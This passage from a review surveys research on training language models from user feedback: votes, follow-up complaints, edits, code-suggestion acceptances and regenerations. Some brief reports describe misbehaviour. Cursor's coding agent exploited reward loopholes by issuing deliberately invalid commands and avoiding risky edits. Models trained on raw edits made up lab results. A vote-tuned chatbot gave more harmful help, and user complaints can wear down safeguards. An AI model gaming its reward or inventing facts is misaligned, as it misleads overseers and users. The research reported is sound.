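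The experiment is weaker evidence about votes than its scores make it seem. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, picked the winners on ArenaHard, and a knowledge test can't show whether Arena's visitors would have preferred the new answers either. The training was ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, so the gain may come from the prompts and the style of the answers, not from the voters' judgments.

Votes can also shape a model without any training, if a company tests many versions and releases the winner. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tried on Arena before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have put the highest rating about two standard errors above the true one. Companies also get unequal amounts of Arena data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available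 weights shared 30%.

### Small batches of votes in RSI Arena

In the first stage of RSI Arena, the newest experiment, ten AI agents each turned the same NVIDIA base model into a chatbot, and people compared the results on a voting site. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot, between 213 and 276 comparisons, and three more days to improve it. A second round of comparisons followed, and both rounds used NVIDIA's own chatbot as the fixed reference.

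Eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to the reference. The median gain was 28 rating points, enough to turn an even match into one that the improved model wins 54% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, and chatbots that gained with voters were no more likely to gain on benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since the agents could also use any other legitimate data and no comparison group worked for three more days without the votes. Not all voters had asked the question themselves, because visitors could draw one from a prepared list instead of writing their own.

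Length had a strong effect on the votes. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive comparisons. The median answer from the chatbot that improved most grew from 61 to 508 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Another chatbot gained 98 points with no change in length, so length doesn't explain all of the gains.

Huang and colleagues adjust their main ratings to remove the advantage of longer and more heavily formatted answers, as Chatbot Arena has done by default since May 2025. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's chatbot stayed clearly ahead of all ten. The adjustment makes sense if voters mistake length for quality. But if voters asked for an explanation and the longer answer explained more, it removes part of what they wanted. The votes don't show which happened.

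The agents' instructions did not mention safety, and the votes did not make up for that. One chatbot's rating from voters rose 68 points while its score on a test of harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5, where a higher score means more harmful help.

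## What does a user's next message say about the last answer?

Few users press a thumbs button, but many send another message, and that message often shows what they thought of the answer. Someone who asked how to remove duplicate rows and got a formula might reply, "No, I want to delete them, not make a new list." This is implicit feedback, meaning that what the user does next is evidence of their judgment. It comes from the person who asked, costs the developer nothing extra, and can supply context that the prompt left out.

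A user's complaint is not yet a preference label, because the user has objected to one answer without choosing another, and a standard reward model can't learn from a sentence of complaint. Usually a language model converts it, which requires recognising the message as feedback, working out what the user objected to, and turning that into something to train on. The training signal therefore still depends on an outsider's interpretation of what the requester meant.

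### Five categories of feedback

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted such messages into five categories. They count words as feedback only if they refer to the model's last answer. The examples below apply their categories to the spreadsheet prompt.

| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks again, as if starting over | "How do I delete repeated rows from a table?" | 37 |
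| Make aware with correction | Points out the error and explains it or gives the fix | "No, I want to delete them, not list them" | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Points out the error and adds nothing | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Will this change my original table?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | Confirms that the answer was good | "Thanks, that worked" | 9 |

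For the last column, one of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 models. Of the 223 that were in English and inoffensive, 77 contained feedback. A second person re-read some of them, and the two agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (kappa = 0.65).

The categories don't cover users who give no feedback. In a comparable set of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators marked 48 errors, but the users gave feedback only 11 times. A user who moves on to the next question may not have noticed the mistake or may not have thought it worth mentioning.

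Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Mixtral, an open language model, search the whole collection. On the hand-read sample it flagged 134 passages, but only 58 of them were among the 101 real cases. The nearly 174,000 examples it found in the full collection therefore contain many errors. Negative examples outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1. The researchers suggest this is because correcting a chatbot helps the user get a better answer, while thanking it achieves little.

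### How often people give feedback, and when it misleads

For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. A language model classified the message that followed each answer. About 82% of these messages contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. When the researchers checked 200 by hand, most of those without clear feedback were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

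Other counts from the same collection are much higher, because no sharp line separates a complaint from a further request. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the messages for a project at Meta. They counted 27% as renewed attempts that included feedback, or 36% when each conversation's opening message was excluded. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. When GPT-4o-mini searched all the conversations they had read, it found only 36% of the feedback they had marked.

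Long conversations contain the most feedback. Jin and colleagues found that after the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were renewed attempts with feedback. People who give up after one answer, or leave satisfied, provide no such feedback.

Training on some of the feedback would also reinforce the wrong behavior. Peng and colleagues found users complaining after a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than other prompts, and in the examples they read, users were often praising the model for answering a request it should have refused. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers, however, so most complaints had other causes.

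### WildFeedback: a complaint becomes a preference pair

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, built preference pairs from WildChat in four steps.

1. GPT-4 checks each user message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision.
2. For each complaint, GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example a short and direct answer.
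3. The conversation up to the disappointing answer becomes the prompt, and that answer becomes the rejected one.
4. GPT-4 writes a new answer with the summary as its instructions, and this becomes the preferred one.

About 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange contained a signal of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and the researchers obtained 20,281 preference pairs. In a second version, smaller models wrote both answers in each pair. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators moderately well on dissatisfaction (kappa = 0.50) and better on satisfaction (0.69).

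In such a pair, the user objected to the rejected answer but never saw the preferred one, and GPT-4's summary might have misstated what the user wanted. The researchers checked 500 pairs by asking GPT-4 which answer was better. Without the summary, GPT-4 often failed to choose the answer that followed the user's wishes. With the summary as a checklist, it chose that answer in more than 70% of the pairs GPT-4 had written, but in only about half of those from the smaller models. The researchers kept all of GPT-4's pairs and discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed the check.

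Shi and colleagues report that models trained on the pairs improved on standard benchmarks and on a test that used the same kind of checklist. That test was not fully independent of the training, because summaries like those in the checklists had also guided the training answers. When judging against a checklist, two human experts agreed on the better answer only 63% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 57% of the time.

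### Meta's method: rewriting with the user's history

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction. A language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a summary of their preferences, called a persona. In one version, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, rewrites its own answer after the user complains about it. The rewrite and the original form a preference pair, and direct preference optimization trains the model on it with the persona as part of the input.

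The other version does not depend on user complaints. The model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and the worst as a pair. This allows training on the many prompts that users never followed up.

To test the models, the researchers held back the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier conversations and judged whether that user would prefer the new model's answer or the one ChatGPT had given. The researchers also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general prompts with no user history. They trained a control model on rewrites it had produced without seeing the complaint or the old answer.

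| Model | Win rate with o3, which knew the user's history | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting alone. The complaints added 5.7 points when the judge had information about the user and half a point when it didn't. In a small study, ten people preferred the model trained on complaint-based rewrites to the original 73% of the time. They were judging other people's conversations, taken from WildChat, and the study did not include the control model.

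The method also depends heavily on a filter. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, as well as examples of low general quality. Training on rewrites raised the score on the user-based test by 23.4 points with this filter, but by only 2.5 without it. Reward models of this kind usually learn from annotators' comparisons, so most of the benefit from users' complaints depends indirectly on annotators' judgments.

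Jin and colleagues also trained on maths conversations with simulated users, and average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. These users pointed to a faulty step that human annotators had already marked as wrong, so their feedback was more reliable than most real complaints.

### WildReward: a complaint becomes a grade

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the user's reaction, without the rewriting step. A language model sorted the messages that followed WildChat answers into explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). When the evidence was weak, it put the message in a fifth, neutral group, which the researchers left out of training.

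Before dropping the neutral messages, the researchers searched them for hidden approval. They counted a neutral message as positive if it was close in topic to a positive one within two turns, which added about 12,000 examples. They also had the language model look for complaints about justified refusals, which led to about 572 corrections. This left roughly 186,000 graded answers.

The reward model estimates the probability that the grade y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score of an answer is

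$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6. Unlike the Bradley-Terry formula, this method doesn't need a second answer for comparison. Like thumbs ratings, though, the grades partly reflect how strict each user is.

The larger WildReward model, with eight billion parameters, had mixed results on standard tests against reward models trained on preference pairs. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, where the best rival reached 95.1%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model picks the correct answer when style and length favour the wrong one, it scored 69.7% and the next best model scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that it did better there because users object to long, wrong answers and the model learns from those objections. Training Llama 3.1 8B with WildReward raised its average score on six benchmarks from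 58.1 to 62.6, while training it with a conventional reward model raised the score to 60.4.

The 572 corrected refusals, about 0.3% of the data, raised the share of test cases in which the smaller WildReward model preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also lowered the share of harmless prompts on which it preferred the helpful answer from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop that gets less attention in the paper.

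The reward model also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared 1,268 users with 10.

### SDPO: the message changes the weight of each word

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that a chatbot can usually correct itself once it has read the user's complaint. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), uses that ability to identify which parts of the original answer were at fault, without categories, rewrites or reward models.

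Their example is a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user points out that they had asked for one word. The method takes the model's original answer and calculates how probable each token was, first with the conversation alone and then with the complaint added to the prompt. The training signal for token i is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{conversation, next message})}{P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{conversation})}$$

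where both probabilities also take the earlier words of the answer into account. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 60%, and 6% once the model has read the complaint. The signal is ln(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 50% to 55%, its signal is about +0.1, so training barely changes it. When the next message has nothing to do with the answer, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing. The researchers show this for a set of examples, including an email draft followed by a multiplication question.

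Researchers trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B, an open model, improved on all five benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A smaller model from the same family gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding prompts. When trained on unselected WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained less on AlpacaEval (1.4 points) and lost 0.6 on the difficult prompts. Most of these changes are small, so chance could explain some of them. Training the smaller model to imitate the logged answers made it much worse, so the gains did not come from copying them.

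SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual, simple answers, the model beat its starting version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed another simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model quickly adapted. Kleine Buening and colleagues worry about this flexibility because the method can't distinguish a reasonable complaint from an attempt to wear down the model's safeguards.

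### Does the content of a complaint help?

Liu and colleagues doubt that a user's feedback consistently helps a model write a better answer. They took 1,000 exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the original models, answer the prompts again. It wrote one answer from the prompt alone and another from the prompt, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher in 19% of cases when given only the prompt, and in 48% when also given the complaint.

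Even with full information, the reward model did not favour the answers that used the feedback. This may be because GPT-4o-mini was given the weaker model's answer and kept some of its faults.

Training gave mixed results too. Liu and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on 20,000 new answers of each kind. Training on answers written with the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worse results in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. The largest gap on WildBench was between a score of 31.8 with the complaint and 51.7 without it. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

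Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and the problem lies in the evaluation. They collected 1,000 real complaints, keeping only those that would apply to anyone with the same question. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised the criticised answers twice, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the complaint and judged whether each revision had dealt with it.

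Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the two revisions against each other, this time without seeing the complaint. The most informative cases are those where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Complaints resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only the version with feedback fixed the problem | 215 | 274 |
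| Judge preferred the fixed version in these cases | 34% | 54% |
| Judge preferred the unfixed version | 63% | 41% |

Many evaluations would therefore count a successful repair as a decline in quality. This could explain part of what Liu and colleagues found, since their reward model was also much less favourable to the feedback when its input left out the complaint.

### Why the judge misses the repair

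A judge who hasn't read the complaint lacks context, like an outsider judging answers to a stranger's prompt. If the problem was that the user runs an old version of the spreadsheet program, the judge can't tell from the two revisions which one solves it. The researchers tried to exclude complaints this personal, but missing context may still cause some of the judge's errors.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the judge's skill, because the mistakes are in the text, where a capable judge could find them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model insert an error into 500 good answers in four ways, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential step, and write a simulated user complaint that explained the fix. In the cases where only the version with feedback had removed the error, the judge preferred that version 81% of the time for the small model but only 55% for the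 large one.

The researchers attribute this to blind spots that models share. Errors that the large model could not fix unaided were also hard for the judge to notice. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the corrected one in 88% of the cases the small model could have fixed without the complaint, and in 72% of the cases where the small model needed it. Style may add to the problem, because the judge seemed to favor changes in tone and formatting, which were more common in revisions made without feedback. Revisions made with feedback more often corrected facts, logic or missing content.

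Even a brief complaint helped in this experiment. The small model fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it.

### How far to trust the resolution rates

The figures of 70% and 89% for real complaints depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments of whether a revision had resolved the complaint. Human annotators checked a sample of its judgments and agreed with it well on the inserted errors (kappa = 0.81), but much less on 63 real cases (kappa = 0.24).

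A kappa of 0.24 is weak agreement, though it makes agreement look worse than it is when most answers are "yes". If the annotators and the model both said yes about 80% of the time, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and this kappa would mean that they agreed about 76% of the time, which still leaves disagreement on roughly one case in four.

The measure's errors matter most for the finding about the judge. The 215 and 274 cases are those where the measure recorded a fix in one revision but not the other, so a mistake about either revision puts a case in the wrong group. If the measure missed one real fix in ten, 9 of every 100 pairs in which both revisions worked would look like successes for feedback alone. In those pairs the judge could reasonably prefer either version. The 34% is therefore less certain than the 55% from the inserted errors, where human agreement was high.

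The measure may also favour revisions that visibly respond to the complaint. It tests whether an answer did what the user asked, and only one of the two models had seen the request when it wrote its revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure an approximation for real data, since doing what a complaint asks doesn't guarantee that the problem is solved. Their annotators could not rule out that a revision had introduced new faults. The researchers tried having people compare the revisions directly, but found it too difficult because the answers were long and covered too many subjects. Nobody asked the original users which revision they wanted.

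The two sides' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. A revision can address the complaint and still be a worse answer to the prompt as written, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues measured. There is strong evidence that a model can use a complaint to repair an answer, especially for inserted errors, but weaker evidence that training on complaints makes a model better for the next user.

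### How much of the feedback is personal

The filter Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to select real complaints gives a rough idea of how many apply only to the person who made them. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether addressing each complaint would improve the answer for anyone with the same question. Complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing essential information counted as general, while those about taste or individual circumstances did not. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The first recipe was a good answer, and most people who ask for pasta don't need a vegan one.

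The model classified 47.9% of the complaints as general and the rest as personal. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications, accepted 86%, rejected 7% and lacked the knowledge to judge the others. The split is still approximate, because a request for more detail could reflect one reader's taste or a gap that most readers would notice.

Dropping the personal complaints makes sense for a model that sees only the prompt. If it trained on the vegan correction, it would learn that an ordinary pasta recipe is a bad answer for everyone. But the personal complaints contain much of what only the requester can contribute. A skilled annotator could have caught many of the general complaints by checking the answer carefully, but could not have known that this user was vegan. Jin and colleagues can use the personal complaints because their model receives the persona along with the prompt,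 so it can favor vegan recipes for that user without changing its answers for everyone else.

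## What do edits, acceptances and regenerations reveal?

People also act directly on an answer. Someone who asked for an email may change a few lines before sending it, a programmer may accept a suggested line of code by pressing one key, and someone who asked for a story may request another version. Unlike a follow-up message, these actions don't require the user to say what was wrong. People edit or accept an answer to get their own work done, not to help the developer.

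### What an edit tells the developer

Editing a draft takes more effort than sending it unchanged, so an edit suggests that the user preferred the new text by enough to justify the work. The developer can store the edited text as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one, which is the form that direct preference optimization requires. The pair doesn't show whether the user would have liked some third answer even more.

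The size of the edit measures what the draft cost the user. Researchers usually calculate it as the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Suppose Alex asks for an email to a friend and receives this draft: "Dear Sam, I am writing to tell you that I found a new flat. Kind regards, Alex." Alex changes it to "Hey Sam, I found a new flat!" Counting words and ignoring punctuation, the distance is 11:

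- one substitution ("Hey" for "Dear")
- seven deletions ("I am writing to tell you that")
- three more deletions ("Kind regards, Alex")

Edit distance is a poor measure of how serious a fault is. If Alex had found a new flatmate rather than a new flat, correcting the mistake would take one substitution. The distance would be 1 for the false statement and 11 for the stiff tone.

### How Gao and colleagues infer a person's taste

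Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use edits to write a description of what the user likes. Their method, CIPHER, doesn't retrain the language model. For each new request it does the following:

1. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one, either one or five of them, and retrieves the descriptions it stored with them.
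2. If there are several, a language model merges them into one description.
3. The model writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft, and the method calculates the distance.
5. If the distance is above a set tolerance, the model writes a new description that explains the edit. Otherwise the method keeps the description it used. Either way, it stores the result for next time.

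After Alex's edit, the description might be "informal, short, no sign-off". When Alex next writes to a friend, the method retrieves that description, and the draft might begin "Hey Sam". A report to Alex's manager resembles other past requests, so the method should retrieve a different description for it. Users can read the descriptions and correct them.

The researchers tested CIPHER over 200 rounds on summaries and on emails. GPT-4 played the user and had a hidden taste for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages. Compared with a model that learned nothing, CIPHER's best versions reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A model that was told the hidden taste reduced it by 86% and 94%. Two simpler methods learned one description for all documents, and on summaries they required 20% and 35% more editing than no learning. A taste inferred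 from one kind of request can thus make answers to other kinds worse.

GPT-4 wrote both the drafts and the edits, and every hidden taste was a short list of style preferences, which a written description captures well. In a test with people, three participants edited 20 outputs to fit a taste the researchers had given them. They left 60% of CIPHER's outputs unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the model that was given the taste. The participants were following instructions and didn't need the text themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the method learns from someone who does.

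The tolerance in step 5 can also record approval that Alex never gave. If Alex sends a draft without reading it, the distance is zero and the method stores its description as though Alex had approved the draft. With a tolerance of one word or more, the flatmate correction would also count as approval.

### Should a model copy the edit or learn from the pair?

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared three ways of training a model on edits. The model can learn to imitate the edited text, learn from pairs of edited text and draft, or learn to keep the predicted edit distance low. They analysed all three mathematically but tested only the first two and combinations of them, because the third was hard to implement.

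Training a model to imitate users' edited answers works well if users fix everything they dislike. Let D be the distance between the model's typical answers and the ideal ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let γ be the smallest chance that an edit produces the ideal answer. Misra and colleagues proved that the edited answers are at most (1 − γ)D from the ideal. If D is 0.5 and γ is 0.8, the gap is at most 0.1. If γ is 0.1, the gap could be as large as 0.45. More data doesn't close this gap, because the model is copying texts that users only partly fixed.

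Training on pairs avoids this problem because it needs only the direction of the change. But the pairs must be varied enough to cover the answers the trained model might give. The proof also assumes that users edit toward better answers more often than away from them, in proportions that match the Bradley-Terry formula.

The researchers tested these predictions on the same two tasks, again with a language model as the user. Thorough editors applied all of their preferences to each draft, and partial editors applied a random selection. After training, a thorough editor corrected the models' answers. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the answer, so lower is better.

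| Training method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Learn from pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

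As the theory predicts, imitation did much better on summaries when the editors were thorough. In one case, learning from pairs alone produced worse summaries than no training, perhaps partly because the models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring. Combining the two methods did best on summaries but not on emails. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

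### Edits that add what the model could not know

Doctors who use an AI system to draft their notes edit the drafts before filing them. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 patient encounters from one such system, made by Abridge AI, where several of them work. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input did not support. A doctor might add a recent lab result or something a colleague mentioned in conversation.

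An outsider could not have made these edits, but a model trained to imitate them learns to make up plausible lab results when it has no real ones.

The real edits are private, so the researchers tested this on simulated ones. Three small open models drafted discharge summaries for patients in a public hospital database. GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the clinician's summary, and the researchers trained the models on the edited versions. After training, all three models covered more of what clinicians had written, but their summaries were less faithful to the patients' records. On a five-point accuracy scale, Qwen 2.5 fell from 3.39 to 1.94, Llama 3.1 from 2.92 to 1.95 and Gemma 3 from 2.32 to 2.14.

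Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label each edit and undo those that the patient's records did not support. Models trained on the filtered text kept most of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients without knowing which model had written them. For eight patients, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. For nine, the model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model.

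The filter changes what the label means. An LLM judge decided which of the clinician's changes to keep, so the preferred answer is now a text that no clinician wrote. The judge agreed with clinicians on about 78% of edits to Gemma's drafts when deciding whether the records supported them, but on only 13 of 25 when deciding whether an edit reflected personal taste. Some facts may also have looked unsupported only because the database was incomplete.

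*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that avoids this problem when drafting emails by learning only from edits to style and format. It would learn from a user replacing "Best regards" with "Thanks" but ignore a corrected date.

### How coding assistants train on acceptances

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on these decisions, and contrasts this with providers that use paid labelers or fixed datasets. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

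$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is lower. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to other suggestions.

The training needs user reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects responses and trains again every 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain reports that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mainly fewer unwanted interruptions.

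Acceptance rate is easy to raise in ways that don't help programmers. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub at first trained its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. That measure can also be raised in unhelpful ways, and an early version of the retrained model favoured longer suggestions too strongly and added unnecessary comments.

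Rejections are even harder to interpret. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) separates suggestions that were bad from moments when the programmer didn't want one. A rejected suggestion can still help, for instance by reminding the programmer of a function's name. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source version of Cursor's approach, records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press tab within ten seconds, so someone who stops to think counts as dissatisfied. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts only explicit cancellations, such as pressing escape, because these are more likely to show frustration.

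The programmer's habits also affect the label. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers who had accepted more suggestions in the past were more likely to accept new ones. As with thumbs ratings, a suggestion may look better simply because a more lenient person saw it.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes using the same approach for Cursor's coding agent, which makes larger changes on request. In live tests against the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't specify how long an edit had to stay. Responses also became 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users.

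During training, the agent learned to exploit two loopholes in the reward. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

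### Does accepted code survive?

Most feedback on the agent arrives within an hour, too soon to show whether the code was good. A developer can track accepted code for longer to see whether the programmer keeps it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) did this for an assistant that helps write automation scripts. Users accepted 65.9% of suggestions, but only 49.1% after excluding those they deleted or heavily edited. So about a quarter of acceptances did not mean the user wanted the code as written.

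How much code programmers keep isn't always a better measure than what they accept. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of GitHub Copilot, found that programmers' ratings of their productivity matched how often they accepted suggestions more closely than how much of the accepted code they kept. One explanation is that a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the programmer rewrites it. But people can feel productive while accepting faulty code, so this finding doesn't show that accepted code is correct.

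Independent researchers have also tracked code written by AI agents after project maintainers accepted it into a shared project ("merged" it). *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compared this code with human code in the same projects. Within 14 days, people had modified 8.3% of the lines from agents that worked under human supervision, 12.0% of those from Devin, which works more independently, and 9.6% of human lines. Over the whole period, agent lines were modified later than human lines, but only for the supervised agents and only when each batch of changes counted equally.

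Comparisons of agent and human code depend heavily on which files are counted. Projects often contain copied third-party code, and 34.1% of the human lines were in folders of such code or in generated files, compared with under 4% of the agent lines. Including them raised the share of human lines that were later modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, which makes agent code look more durable by comparison. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes a study of 182 projects by Xia and Miller, who found that agent code disappeared at about the same rate as human code but needed more corrections.

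Survival is only indirect evidence of correctness, because an error can remain for years in code that nobody runs or reads, and good code may change when the project's needs change. Merged code has also usually passed some kind of review, so these results are weak evidence about suggestions that a programmer accepted in a second or two.

### What a request for another answer can mean

Most chatbots have a button that generates a new answer to the same prompt. A developer could treat the first answer as rejected and the second as preferred, but pressing the button shows only that the user wanted another answer. The first may have been wrong, or the user may have been curious or wanted several options, such as names for a cat.

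Jin and colleagues give two examples of users who repeated a request in writing without explaining why. One asked for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, then asked again for the "best" ones, which suggests disappointment. The other asked for 20 more ideas for a summer camp, then for another 20, and probably just wanted a longer list.

Suppose 60% of regenerations come from dissatisfied users, who prefer the second answer 80% of the time, and the rest come from users who are equally likely to prefer either answer. Users then prefer the second answer in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of cases, so if every regeneration were labeled as a preference for the second answer, almost a third of the training labels would be wrong.

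OpenAI reduced this problem in 2023 by asking ChatGPT users to say, after a regeneration, whether the new answer was better, worse or about the same. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 62.9% said they had answered this question at least once. The researchers had looked for people who gave feedback, so the share among all users was probably lower. They did not ask why people regenerated answers.

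No study described here measured how often each motive applies. Developers could learn more from what the user does with the two versions. For example, copying the first after seeing the second suggests curiosity, while copying the second suggests that the first fell short. Developers could check how reliable these clues are by asking a small sample of users for their reasons.

### Comparing the signals

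| Signal | How often it occurs | Cost to the user | How clearly it points to a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Mostly when the user will send, file or run the result | From a few seconds to a full rewrite | Shows the passage and a replacement, but not the reason |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | Constantly in coding tools | One keystroke, or nothing | Poorly, since a rejection may reflect bad timing |
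| Regeneration | Unknown share of answers | A click and a short wait | Poorly, and only for the answer as a whole |

Edits are the most informative of the three, but only when users make them. Suppose one draft in ten contains a factual error, and users read half of their drafts and correct every error they see. Of 100 drafts, they would correct five, and five of the 95 they left alone would still be wrong. An edit is then firm evidence of an error, but an untouched draft is still about half as likely as an average draft to contain one. A developer who counts untouched drafts as good answers would also reward the errors that users didn't notice.

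## Whom do hired annotators and volunteering users each represent?

A developer can't ask everyone who uses its chatbot to judge answers, so it can hire annotators or rely on users who volunteer a vote or a thumbs rating. Annotators will work through any list of prompts, but they come from particular labour markets and have to pass a screening. The volunteers are a small, self-selected group. Both groups can be compared with the full population of users.

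That target is not always easy to define, because many of OpenAI's customers in the InstructGPT project built products for other people. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people don't necessarily want.

### What developers have disclosed about their annotators

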